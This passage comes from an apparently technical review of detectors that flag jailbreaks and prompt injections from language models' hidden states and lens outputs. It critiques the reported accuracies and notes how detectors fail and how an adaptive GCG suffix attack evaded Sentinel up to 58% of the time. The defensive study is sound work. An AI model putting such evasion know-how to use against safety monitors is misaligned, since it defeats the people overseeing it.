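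Belrose and colleagues recorded the log-probability that the lens gave each possible answer at every layer. With four answers and 36 layers, a question yields 144 numbers. On ordinary prompts, these numbers follow patterns as the model settles on an answer. The researchers expected an injection to disturb those patterns.

They fitted two standard outlier detectors to clean prompts only, so the detectors could not learn the wording of the attack. An isolation forest splits the data at random again and again, and counts how few splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. The local outlier factor compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours:

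$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

$N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest clean examples, and $\rho$ is the local density. A value near 1 means that the region around $x$ is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. A much larger value indicates that $x$ is an outlier.

The next table shows AUROCs for the two lenses, both with the local outlier factor, and for a baseline without a lens. The baseline, in the last column, measures how far a prompt's hidden state at one middle layer lies from those of clean prompts, allowing for how much those normally vary.

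| Dataset | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC-TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was nearly perfect on the first five datasets, which involve simple classifications, such as whether a film review is positive. The logit lens was much worse on four of them, partly because of the outlier detector. With an isolation forest as the detector, the logit lens scored between 0.78 and 0.95 on all five.

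The last column matters most for choosing between lenses and hidden states. The single hidden state matched or beat the tuned lens on everything except ARC-Challenge, and it needed neither a trained lens nor a list of possible answers. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two, because the lens covers all the layers in little detail and the hidden state covers one layer in full.

### A replication on larger models

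Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with OmniLens, their version of the tuned lens that needs less compute. They used the same nine datasets, added LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and tested GPT-2 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The table shows average AUROCs for the local outlier factor, first for the five classification datasets and then for all ten.

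| Model and datasets | Logit lens | OmniLens | Full tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, five | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2, all ten | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| Llama 3 8B, five | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3 8B, all ten | 0.920 | 0.893 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3 70B, five | 0.999 | 0.997 | not trained |
| Llama 3 70B, all ten | 0.862 | 0.889 | not trained |

This time the plain logit lens did as well as the trained lenses on the five easy datasets, and on the 8B model it had the best average over all ten. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the large gap in the original experiment seems specific to Pythia. But the two experiments differed in more than the model, because the new prompts left out the worked examples that came before each question in the original.

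Training a lens may still help on the largest model (70B), where OmniLens reached an AUROC of 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, while the logit lens reached 0.68 and 0.56. But these tests used only 200 questions per dataset, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 would have little practical use.

Every lens detected attacks poorly on knowledge questions, probably because of the form of the answers. Science questions have new answer words each time, and the probabilities of those words vary widely even without an attack. Label probabilities in classification tasks follow a more regular pattern because every question has the same few labels. A failure of the attack does not explain the poor detection, since the 70B model gave the planted answer every time on at least half of the datasets.

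Ordinary chat would be harder still, because most requests have no fixed set of answers to track. For a jailbreak detector of this kind, someone would have to choose the words to track, which is also the main weakness of HiddenDetect. Fitting the detector only to clean prompts would avoid dependence on known attacks, but it could then flag any unusual prompt, harmful or not. These experiments also used a single injected sentence that varied only in the planted answer, and a simple text search could have found it.

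### Uncertainty from token to token

A detector can avoid choosing words by using only the shape of each probability distribution. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied the logit lens to every token position in the prompt and measured the entropy of the predicted next token:

$$H_t^\ell = -\sum_k p_{t,k}^\ell \ln p_{t,k}^\ell$$

Here $p_{t,k}^\ell$ is the probability that the lens gives token $k$ at position $t$ and layer $\ell$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens with probabilities of 71%, 26% and 3%, the entropy is about 0.7, and the maximum for three tokens is about 1.1.

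Nikolenko and colleagues' formula for the logit lens omits the final normalisation. This omission matters more for entropy than for HiddenDetect's cosine similarity. Doubling every logit shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, so entropy falls even though the ranking stays the same.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, they computed $T-1$ entropies at each of eight layers. They then measured how steadily entropy rises or falls as the prompt goes on. Their monotonicity score is the share of steps in the direction that usually goes with harmful prompts on that model:

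$$\mathrm{mono}^\ell = \frac{\text{number of steps with } d\,(H_{t+1}^\ell - H_t^\ell) > 0}{T-2}$$

The $T-1$ entropies have $T-2$ steps between them. The direction $d$ is −1 for Llama and Qwen, where entropy tends to fall on harmful prompts, and +1 for Gemma, where it tends to rise. If the entropies are 3.0, 2.6, 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, three of the four steps go down, so with $d = -1$ the score is 0.75.

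A second score, Kendall's $\tau$, compares every pair of positions instead of only neighbouring ones. It is the share of pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. In the example, entropy rises in one of the ten pairs and falls in nine, so $\tau$ is −0.8.

Nikolenko and colleagues tested three sets of harmful prompts against two sets of harmless ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the six combinations, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model and at the last layer.

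| Model | Monotonicity: 69% / last | Kendall's $\tau$: 69% / last |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 / 0.865 | 0.798 / 0.718 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 / 0.929 | 0.752 / 0.743 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 / 0.567 | 0.796 / 0.458 |

They conclude that the useful signal is the trend in entropy, not its average level, and that this signal is strongest in the middle layers. The results on Gemma fit the second claim well, but on Qwen the last layer is almost as good. Their supplementary tables also weaken the first claim. At the last layer, the average entropy of the prompt reached 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, much better than Kendall's $\tau$ at any of the tested layers.

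The values in those tables may be somewhat too high. None is below 0.5, and the value for Kendall's $\tau$ at Gemma's last layer is 0.553, compared with 0.458 in the main results. Nikolenko and colleagues may have picked the better direction separately for each pair of datasets. Even with these possibly inflated values, the evidence for a special signal in the middle layers is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

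### What the entropy scores respond to

The paper's title mentions jailbreaks, but its harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist largely of plain harmful requests. Adding a role-play story or a suffix to these requests could change the entropy trend completely. The Llama and Gemma models were also base models without refusal training, so they had no trained refusals for such additions to prevent.

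The scores did much worse when Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. The average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. The researchers take this as confirmation that the score reflects a prompt's structure and not its harmfulness.

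They also attribute the collapse to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would bring the AUROC to about 0.5. The AUROC against StrongREJECT on Llama was 0.090, which means the harmless prompt scored as more harmful than the harmful one in 91% of pairs. The two sets must differ in some systematic way, and prompt length is an obvious candidate.

Prompt length may also explain why, on Llama, the highest entropy at any position in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, before the model has done much processing. A longer prompt has more positions and therefore more chances of a high maximum. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy, but they did not test how well length alone would separate the prompts.

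The method also takes more computation than it appears to. Applying the unembedding matrix once in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 525 million multiplications. Answering a prompt requires this step only at the final position, but computing the entropy scores requires it at every position. Reading one layer adds about 7% to the computation needed to process the prompt, and reading all eight adds roughly 50%. A linear probe at the final position takes only a few thousand multiplications in total.

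Nikolenko and colleagues left a comparison with hidden-state probes to future work, although they had already computed the hidden states that the probes would use.

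## Classifiers on one or several layers

A probe classifies a prompt directly from the model's hidden states, without the word scores that logit-lens detectors use. The simplest detectors apply one probe to one layer, and others combine several layers.

### One probe on one layer

*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a one-layer detector that checks instructions for household robots. Some of the unsafe instructions are openly harmful, such as "ignite the curtain". Others sound ordinary but are dangerous to carry out, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The paper calls these textual and physical jailbreaks, but neither type has a wrapper, so PRISM's results show how well one layer works on unsafe requests that nobody has tried to disguise.

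PRISM takes the hidden state of the last token after layer $\ell$ and rescales each number to have the same average and spread across the training prompts. It then fits a logistic regression to the rescaled vector $\tilde h^{\ell}$:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(w \cdot \tilde h^{\ell}(x_i) + b),\,y_i\big) + \frac{1}{C}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The objective is like that of MULI, the classifier on first-token probabilities, but the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps all the weights small instead of pushing most to zero. Some penalty is necessary because the probe could otherwise fit almost any labels perfectly. Even Qwen2.5 3B, the smallest Qwen model tested, has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, and the probe had only 480 training prompts at a time.

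Wang and colleagues trained a probe on every layer and kept the one with the best cross-validated accuracy. The best layer was 27 of 36 in the 3B model and 26 of 48 in the 14B model, so the best depth varies even within one model family. They used the same 600 prompts to choose the layer and to measure accuracy, so the reported accuracy is slightly inflated.

| Detector | Openly harmful instructions caught | Physical hazards caught | False positive rate |
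|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM on Qwen2.5 3B | 93.8% | 81.3% | 13.7% |
| Word counts | 94.7% | 70.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B as a judge | 98.2% | 86.6% | 27.3% |

The judge is the same model answering "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" in words. When Wang and colleagues lowered PRISM's threshold until it matched the judge's false positive rate, PRISM caught 91.4% of the physical hazards, but its lead over the judge was not statistically significant. PRISM's overall accuracy was 86.2%. Two more complex classifiers on the same layer reached about 83%, so the simple boundary did not limit PRISM's accuracy.

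A classifier that only counts words was correct 79.8% of the time, so much of PRISM's accuracy could come from vocabulary. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second test from pairs of objects and places. Every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe instructions, so only the combination makes an instruction dangerous. The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.497 on this test, while PRISM had 0.905.

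Even that result partly reflected memorisation. Each pair appears in many differently worded sentences, so a probe can learn that a particular pair is unsafe without learning why. When trained on labels unrelated to physical danger, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.735. When all sentences about a pair were kept together in either the training or the test data, PRISM's AUROC fell to 0.718, and the AUROC with the unrelated labels fell to 0.398. The hidden state does contain information about physical danger beyond the words, but much less than the first score suggested. On a fixed sample of 2,000 of these instructions, PRISM wrongly flagged 35% of the safe ones and missed 31% of the unsafe ones.

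The training examples also limit what a probe detects. A probe trained only on safe and openly harmful instructions caught 89.4% of the openly harmful ones but only 19.8% of the physical hazards. Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of danger and found an angle of 76° between their weights. When they instead split the unsafe prompts at random 200 times, the angle averaged 60° and never reached 76°. The two kinds of danger therefore seem to have partly different directions in the hidden state. Something similar may explain why He and colleagues' probes, trained only on plain harmful requests, missed some jailbreaks.

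### Why one layer may miss a jailbreak

A probe at the wrong layer may learn something other than harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares probes at layers 8 and 16. The layer-16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, but the layer-8 probe reached only 0.643. The layer-8 probe was much better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart (AUROC 0.866), so it mostly detected the topic. The layer-16 probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences.

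The best layer can also depend on the wrapper. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, added 16 short texts to harmful prompts. Some told the model that the content before or after them was fictional or artistic. Others asked it to imagine being a detective, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about flowers. The researchers trained a probe $p_\ell$ on every layer and measured the share of harmful prompts $P$ that each probe flagged:

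$$R_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\mathbf{1}\big[p_\ell(x) > 0.5\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the probe's score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, probes on early layers still flagged most harmful prompts when text was added in front, but probes on deeper layers missed many of them. Text added at the end mainly affected the middle layers. In Qwen3 4B, probes on early layers caught prompts that began by calling the content fictional, but probes on the final layers mostly missed them.

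No single layer caught every variation, but the layers rarely failed on the same ones. This is the main argument for combining layers. But $R_\ell$ covers only harmful prompts. A probe on an early layer that flags any prompt with an unusual opening would produce the same pattern, even if it detected nothing about the request. Ruling this out would require testing harmless prompts with the same added texts.

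Liu and colleagues also measured how much altering a prompt changed its hidden states, using one minus the cosine similarity between the original and altered states, averaged over all layers. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average change was 0.09 for added openings and 0.47 for added endings. They interpret small changes as a sign of stealthy attacks that preserve the harmful meaning, and large changes as a sign of disruption. But an added ending also changes the words closest to the token that the probe reads, which could explain much of the difference.

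### How Sentinel combines layers

Liu and colleagues used these differences between layers to build a detector called Sentinel. They trained a small neural network with 100 hidden units on each layer and discarded the layers with a low AUROC. For each remaining layer, they then recorded how strongly its probe responded to each of the $M$ ways of altering a harmful prompt:

$$B_\ell = (s_{\ell 1}, s_{\ell 2}, \dots, s_{\ell M})$$

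This list is the layer's behaviour vector, and $s_{\ell j}$ is the probe's score for alteration $j$. Two layers with similar behaviour vectors catch and miss the same kinds of prompts, so using both adds little. Suppose there are three alterations and three layers:

| Layer | Role-play | Added opening | Added ending | Similarity to layer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
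| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The method goes through the layers from the highest AUROC to the lowest. It keeps a layer only if the cosine similarity between its behaviour vector and that of every layer already chosen is below a limit. With a limit of 0.9, it would drop a layer whose similarity to a chosen layer is 0.9 or higher, even if that layer were a better detector than one it keeps later. The method chose layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B it chose 1, 2, 3, 6 and 20, so it doesn't always remove neighbouring layers.

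Sentinel then joins the hidden states of the chosen layers $S$ into one long vector and trains a final classifier on it. If that classifier is linear, its score is a sum of one term per layer:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{\ell \in S} w_\ell \cdot h^{\ell}(x)$$

A classifier trained on several layers together can also learn from differences between them, such as a signal that is strong in an early layer and weak in a late one. Averaging the scores of separately trained probes can't identify that combination as a warning sign.

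Liu and colleagues describe the final classifier as logistic regression in one place and as a small neural network in another. Five layers of Llama 3.1 8B give the classifier 20,480 inputs, so a network with 100 hidden units has about two million weights. That is consistent with the paper's figure of under five million parameters, but it is a lot to fit with 1,600 training prompts. The choice of layers seems to matter little, since deliberately choosing a worse set lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 90.3%.

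### Sentinel's accuracy and its false alarms

Liu and colleagues compared Sentinel with three other detectors that need access to the model's internals. HiddenDetect looks for refusal words in the middle layers, JBShield looks for signs of harmful and jailbreak concepts within individual layers, and GradSafe uses gradients. One test set, "Labelled", mixes toxic and neutral texts, some from Twitter. The other, PIJ, consists of jailbreak prompts, according to the paper. The last row gives the accuracy of flagging everything and is not from the paper.

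| Detector | Accuracy on Labelled | Accuracy on PIJ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 84.3% | 91.2% |
| JBShield | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| GradSafe | 32.2% | 66.5% |
| Flagging every prompt | about 84% | 100% |

The PIJ accuracy appears to be the share of prompts flagged, because Liu and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 8B probes flagged 91.1% of that set. A test with only attacks doesn't measure false alarms, so the 19-point lead over JBShield may be due only to a lower threshold.

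It is also unclear whether PIJ contains only jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues describe it as 5,000 jailbreak prompts, but *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a guide from the security company HiddenLayer, lists the 5,000-row source as 60% benign and 40% jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues don't say which rows they used. If they used all of them and counted each as an attack, Sentinel must have flagged at least 85% of the benign prompts.

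The Labelled set does contain harmless texts, and Sentinel performs poorly on it. The precision and recall in the paper's appendix imply that about 84% of the texts are toxic. For every 1,000 texts, the Llama 3.1 8B version caught about 836 of 844 toxic ones but also flagged about 149 of 156 harmless ones. Across the six models, the implied false positive rate ranged from 91% to 100%.

A different threshold would help only somewhat, because the AUROC on this set was 0.60 to 0.78 in the paper's main comparison. (For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.78 in the main table but 0.88 in the appendix.) At a 1% false positive rate, Sentinel caught 5% to 26% of the toxic texts.

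The training data probably explains these false alarms. The harmful examples were 1,000 descriptions of sexual images. The harmless ones were 1,000 sentences about "the beauty of home life", which an OpenAI model wrote in at most 20 words each to convey warmth, comfort or happiness. Neither group contains a jailbreak or even an ordinary question. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by learning to recognise pleasant home scenes and flagging everything else, including most tweets.

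On three sets of harmful prompts for image generators, which resemble the training data much more closely, Sentinel produced no false alarms and caught more attacks than Llama Guard 3. On I2P, one of the three sets, the Llama 3.1 8B version of Sentinel caught 93%, compared with 36% for Llama Guard 3.

One result does suggest that Sentinel learned something more general. Without further training, it was 97.0% accurate at separating ordinary conversations from jailbreaks spread over several messages. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many of each they tested or how many ordinary conversations Sentinel flagged.

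These problems also affect the paper's best evidence that jailbreaks leave the harm signal intact. Liu and colleagues report that wrappers such as role-play reduced the model's refusals by 41%, while mid-layer probes' performance fell by only 6%. A probe that flags nearly everything except home scenes would also keep flagging a harmful prompt after someone added a story to it, so this result would strongly support reading hidden states only if the probes could detect harm.

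### Attacking one layer and several

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of Sentinel. They adapted GCG, the attack that searches for a suffix, to push the detector's score below its threshold. The attack always succeeded against a version that read only one layer, taking 13 steps on average. Its success rate against the full version started at 17% and never rose above 58%, even with up to 500 steps.

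The researchers attribute this to conflicts between layers, since changes that lowered the score in early layers often raised it in later ones. This is better evidence for combining layers than the accuracy figures, because both versions were trained on the same data. But an attack success rate of up to 58% is still a serious problem and contradicts the paper's claim of more than 94% accuracy under adaptive attack.

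A stricter version of the attack also had to keep the hidden states close to those of the original, refused prompt, and it never succeeded. This failure is not good evidence of safety, because a real attacker has no reason to accept the extra restriction.

### Averaging votes over a range of layers

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, combined layers without training weights for them. Their detector stores the hidden states of about 64,000 labelled examples. For a new prompt, it finds the $k$ stored examples with the most similar hidden states at each layer and calculates the share that are attacks. It then averages these shares over a continuous range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

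$$p^{\ell}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k^{\ell}(x)} y_i \qquad\qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} p^{\ell}(x)$$

$N_k^\ell(x)$ is the set of nearest examples at layer $\ell$, and $y_i$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless example. If four of the five nearest examples are attacks at one layer, five at a second and three at a third, the shares are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, and the score is 0.8. SALLIE can also compress the hidden states first to save time and remove noise.

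SALLIE covers jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images. Azov and colleagues tested it on small models that accept both, including Google's Gemma 3 4B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Vision. They compared three ways of adjusting it to a new model. With shared settings, every model uses the same $k$, compression, relative layer range and threshold. With threshold-only calibration, only the threshold differs between models. With full calibration, all four settings can differ. Text and images have separate settings in every case.

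The table shows F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Model and input | Shared settings | Own threshold | All settings its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
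| Gemma 4, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Gemma 4 is the most informative case because Azov and colleagues did not use it to choose the shared settings. Adjusting only the threshold raised its F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98, so the shared choice of layers and neighbours worked for Gemma 4 too, but its scores were on a different scale. On Phi-3.5 images, adjusting only the threshold worked slightly better than adjusting every setting. Adjusting more settings increases the risk of overfitting the validation data.

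Fully calibrated thresholds can differ widely between models. For images on Phi-3.5, SALLIE uses 11 neighbours at each of eight layers, which gives 88 votes, and about six votes for "attack" are enough to flag a prompt. On Gemma 3, it needs about 178 of 187 votes. An operator who moved a threshold from one model to the other would either miss nearly every attack or flag far too many harmless images.

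A threshold may not carry over to new prompts on the same model either. Azov and colleagues set every threshold to allow at most 0.1% false positives on the validation data. On the test data, the fully calibrated detector wrongly flagged 6% of harmless texts on Gemma 3 and 11% of harmless images on Phi-3.5. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a larger increase in false positives, from 1% on ordinary instructions to 26% on a benchmark's harmless prompts.

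SALLIE needs more memory and time than a linear probe because it stores and searches its examples. For images on Gemma 3, the uncompressed hidden states from 17 layers take up 10.4 GB, and searching them adds about a second per prompt. Compression cuts the search to under 50 milliseconds with almost the same accuracy.

### A learned comparison on a single layer

The detector most similar to SALLIE is Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They argue that detectors fitted only to harmless prompts tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless prompts for attacks, so RCS compares a prompt with both harmless and malicious examples. Their criticism would also apply to the detector of Liang and colleagues, which learns the usual pattern of probe scores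 for harmless prompts.

The version that Azov and colleagues tested uses one layer for text and one for images. A small neural network first converts the hidden state into a shorter vector $z$, with training that moves harmless and malicious examples apart. The score is the difference between two distances:

$$s(x) = d_{40}^{\,\text{harmless}}(z) - d_{40}^{\,\text{malicious}}(z)$$

Here $d_{40}$ is the distance to the 40th-nearest example in that group. A high score means the prompt is closer to the malicious examples. The next table compares RCS with fully calibrated SALLIE and some other detectors from the same tests.

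| Detector and model | Text jailbreaks missed | Image jailbreaks missed | False positives, text | False positives, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 39% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE, Gemma 3 | 20% | 24% | 6% | 0% |
| RCS, Phi-3.5 | 17% | 1% | 32% | 9% |
| RCS, Gemma 3 | 31% | 0% | 4% | 34% |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA 1.6 | 17% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| PIShield, Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
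| GPT-4.1 Mini as a judge | 7% | 33% | 0% | 0.2% |

On Phi-3.5, RCS had an overall F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for SALLIE. But about 60% of the test prompts were attacks, so F1 understates how much false alarms would matter on a real service. On the text prompts, RCS caught about 94% of all attacks, including prompt injections, and SALLIE caught 66%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 12% of SALLIE's alarms would be correct, compared with 0.3% of RCS's. An operator could raise the RCS threshold, but the existing one had already met the 0.1% limit on the validation data.

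On Gemma 3, SALLIE had a higher average F1 than RCS, 0.84 compared with 0.81. RCS's score depended heavily on the random starting point of its training. Two of three runs scored 0.88 and 0.89, and the third scored 0.65. SALLIE doesn't have this variation because it doesn't train a network. Neither method is clearly better overall, although SALLIE kept its false positive rate closer to the limit in most of these tests.

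PIShield, a logistic regression on one layer, shows how badly the choice of layer can go wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, layer 1 did best on the validation data, but the resulting detector flagged every harmless prompt in the test data. HiddenDetect, by contrast, missed all the FigStep images, which show harmful requests as text, although it had ranked such attacks fairly well on the same model in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

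The text results are weak evidence of how well SALLIE detects jailbreak wrappers, because the 313 text jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT and so were mostly plain harmful requests. SALLIE missed 39% of the 313 on Phi-3.5. Only about 1,700 of its nearly 20,000 malicious examples were text jailbreaks, so a new text jailbreak may have few similar neighbours.

These tests also don't show whether averaging layers is better than using the best single layer. Every range that Azov and colleagues tried covered at least a quarter of the model, and RCS differs from SALLIE in more than the number of layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic made a more direct comparison for its own probes and found that using many layers improves performance substantially.

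### Finding patterns with tensor decomposition

All of these detectors read one token position. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis instead used every position, one layer at a time. They arranged the hidden states of many prompts in a three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor, with one dimension each for the prompt $n$, the token position $t$ and the place $k$ in the hidden state. They then approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

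$$H^{\ell}_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

For each pattern $r$, $b$ describes how the pattern varies over token positions, and $c$ describes which numbers in the hidden state it involves. The value $a_{nr}$ measures how strongly the pattern appears in prompt $n$. All prompts share the same patterns, so 20 values of $a$ represent each prompt at that layer. A small classifier uses these values to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

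The researchers repeated this for every layer of their eight models and reported high F1 scores for all of them. Mamba 2.8B is the only one that is not a transformer. Instead of using attention, it updates a running summary as it reads each token. The method worked on Mamba with both the output of the component that replaces attention and the output of the whole layer. Hidden-state detection therefore doesn't seem to depend on attention, although one small model is limited evidence.

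The test was fairly easy. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play, invented personas and instructions to ignore safety rules, and none came from GCG or PAIR. The researchers also have to bring prompts of different lengths to the same number of tokens to fit them into one block. If the jailbreaks were longer than the harmless prompts, the classifier could have used length to tell them apart.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the layer scores to disrupt attacks. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, they skipped every layer whose estimated jailbreak probability was above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the replies to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. The 78 include cases where the model produced broken or repetitive text, so a stopped jailbreak wasn't necessarily a refusal.

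Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona or role-play prompts that repeated their instructions throughout. The researchers suggest that some attacks affect many layers without producing a strong signal in any one. An attack with a probability of 0.6 at every layer would never reach the 0.7 threshold, but a detector that combines the layers could still flag it.

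## What each method can and cannot see

Many of the detectors described so far compute a weighted sum of numbers from inside the model. They differ in which layers the numbers come from and how they get their weights. Writing them in one notation makes it easier to tell whether a detector lacks the necessary information or just has poor weights.

### One formula for several detectors

Let $g^{\ell} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_N^{\ell})$ be the hidden state at the final prompt position after layer $\ell$, put through the model's final normalisation. A linear detector that uses a set of layers $S$ has the score

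$$s(x) = b + \sum_{\ell \in S} v_\ell \cdot g^{\ell}(x)$$

Here $v_\ell$ contains one weight for each number in the state.

| Detector | Layers | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of chosen refusal words | last | the words' columns in the unembedding matrix, added up |
| Classifier on all first-token logits | last | training, with one weight per token |
| Logit lens with a word list | several | the same sum of columns at every layer |
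| Tuned lens with a word list | several | that sum, adjusted by a trained matrix for each layer |
| Probe | any one | training, with one weight per number in the state |
| Multi-layer classifier | several | training, with separate weights for each layer |

Probes usually skip the final normalisation or use their own rescaling. Some detectors are not linear. For example, Free Jailbreak Detection uses the highest first-token probability, and SALLIE compares a prompt with stored examples. These nonlinear detectors still can't use information that is missing from their inputs.

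A detector that sums the logits of chosen words measures only one direction of the normalised hidden state at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state could change along 4,095 other directions without affecting that sum.

### From token weights to hidden-state weights

A classifier on all the first-token logits has a weight $w_k$ for each token. If $c_k$ is that token's column in the unembedding matrix $W_U$, its logit is $u_k = g^{L} \cdot c_k$. The weighted sum of the logits is therefore

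$$\sum_k w_k u_k = \sum_k w_k\,(g^{L} \cdot c_k) = g^{L} \cdot \Big(\sum_k w_k c_k\Big) = g^{L} \cdot v \qquad\text{with}\qquad v = W_U w$$

So every linear classifier on the logits is also a linear classifier on the last normalised hidden state. (Papers that store the matrix with one row per token write the weights as $W^\top w$.)

The reverse holds if the columns of $W_U$ span all the dimensions of the hidden state, which means that the matrix has full rank. For any weights $v$ on the state, these token weights then give the same score:

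$$w = W_U^\top\,(W_U W_U^\top)^{-1}\,v$$

With full rank, the logits therefore lose nothing of the last normalised state, which fits the last-layer results of Zhao, Xu and colleagues.

The two classifiers can still learn different boundaries from the same data. In Llama 3.1 8B, both can draw exactly the same boundaries, but the logit version has 128,256 weights and the hidden-state version has 4,096. A penalty on the weights also favours different boundaries in each version. MULI's penalty favours those that depend on the logits of only a few tokens.

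In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used the same relationship to reconstruct hidden prompts. They compressed the first-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat to the size of one hidden state and trained another model to write out the prompt. It recovered 24.3% of test prompts word for word. A version trained on probabilities from 32 reply tokens recovered 51.1% when given 64. The first token's distribution evidently carries far more information than how likely the model is to refuse, but some details of a prompt become easier to recover later in the reply.

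### What the output leaves out

The final normalisation removes the overall scale of the hidden state, so the states (1, 7) and (2, 14) produce the same logits, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some models also subtract the average of the state's numbers at this step. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports that Pythia does this, while Llama and Qwen only divide by the scale. A probe on the raw state can use the scale, which would help if a certain type of attack produced unusually large numbers.

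Softmax removes a constant shared by all the logits:

$$\ln p_k = u_k - \ln\sum_j e^{u_j}$$

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that someone who has only the probabilities can't recover a constant added to every logit. This rarely matters for a detector that uses differences between tokens, because the constant cancels. Losing the constant also loses no information about the normalised state, unless some change to that state would move every logit by the same amount. Nazir and colleagues found that they could easily avoid this loss by using slightly more tokens than the state has dimensions.

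Much more is lost when a commercial service returns only the most probable tokens. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, simulated this for a score based on refusal and compliance words in Llama 3.1 8B. With the top 20 tokens, only about 2% to 3% of the listed words were visible at a typical step, and the score had almost no correlation with the one computed from all the logits. Even with the top 200, the correlation was 0.04 on GCG prompts. Candogan and colleagues' detector can work with such services because it uses the shape of the top probabilities instead of particular words.

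Some services let customers raise a chosen token's logit. Nazir and colleagues describe how to find a token's hidden probability by testing how much its logit must be raised to make it the most likely token. They estimate that testing about 4,600 tokens would be enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of all 100,277. But each token takes several queries, so the method is useful for studying a model but far too slow for checking every prompt.

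### An example with two numbers

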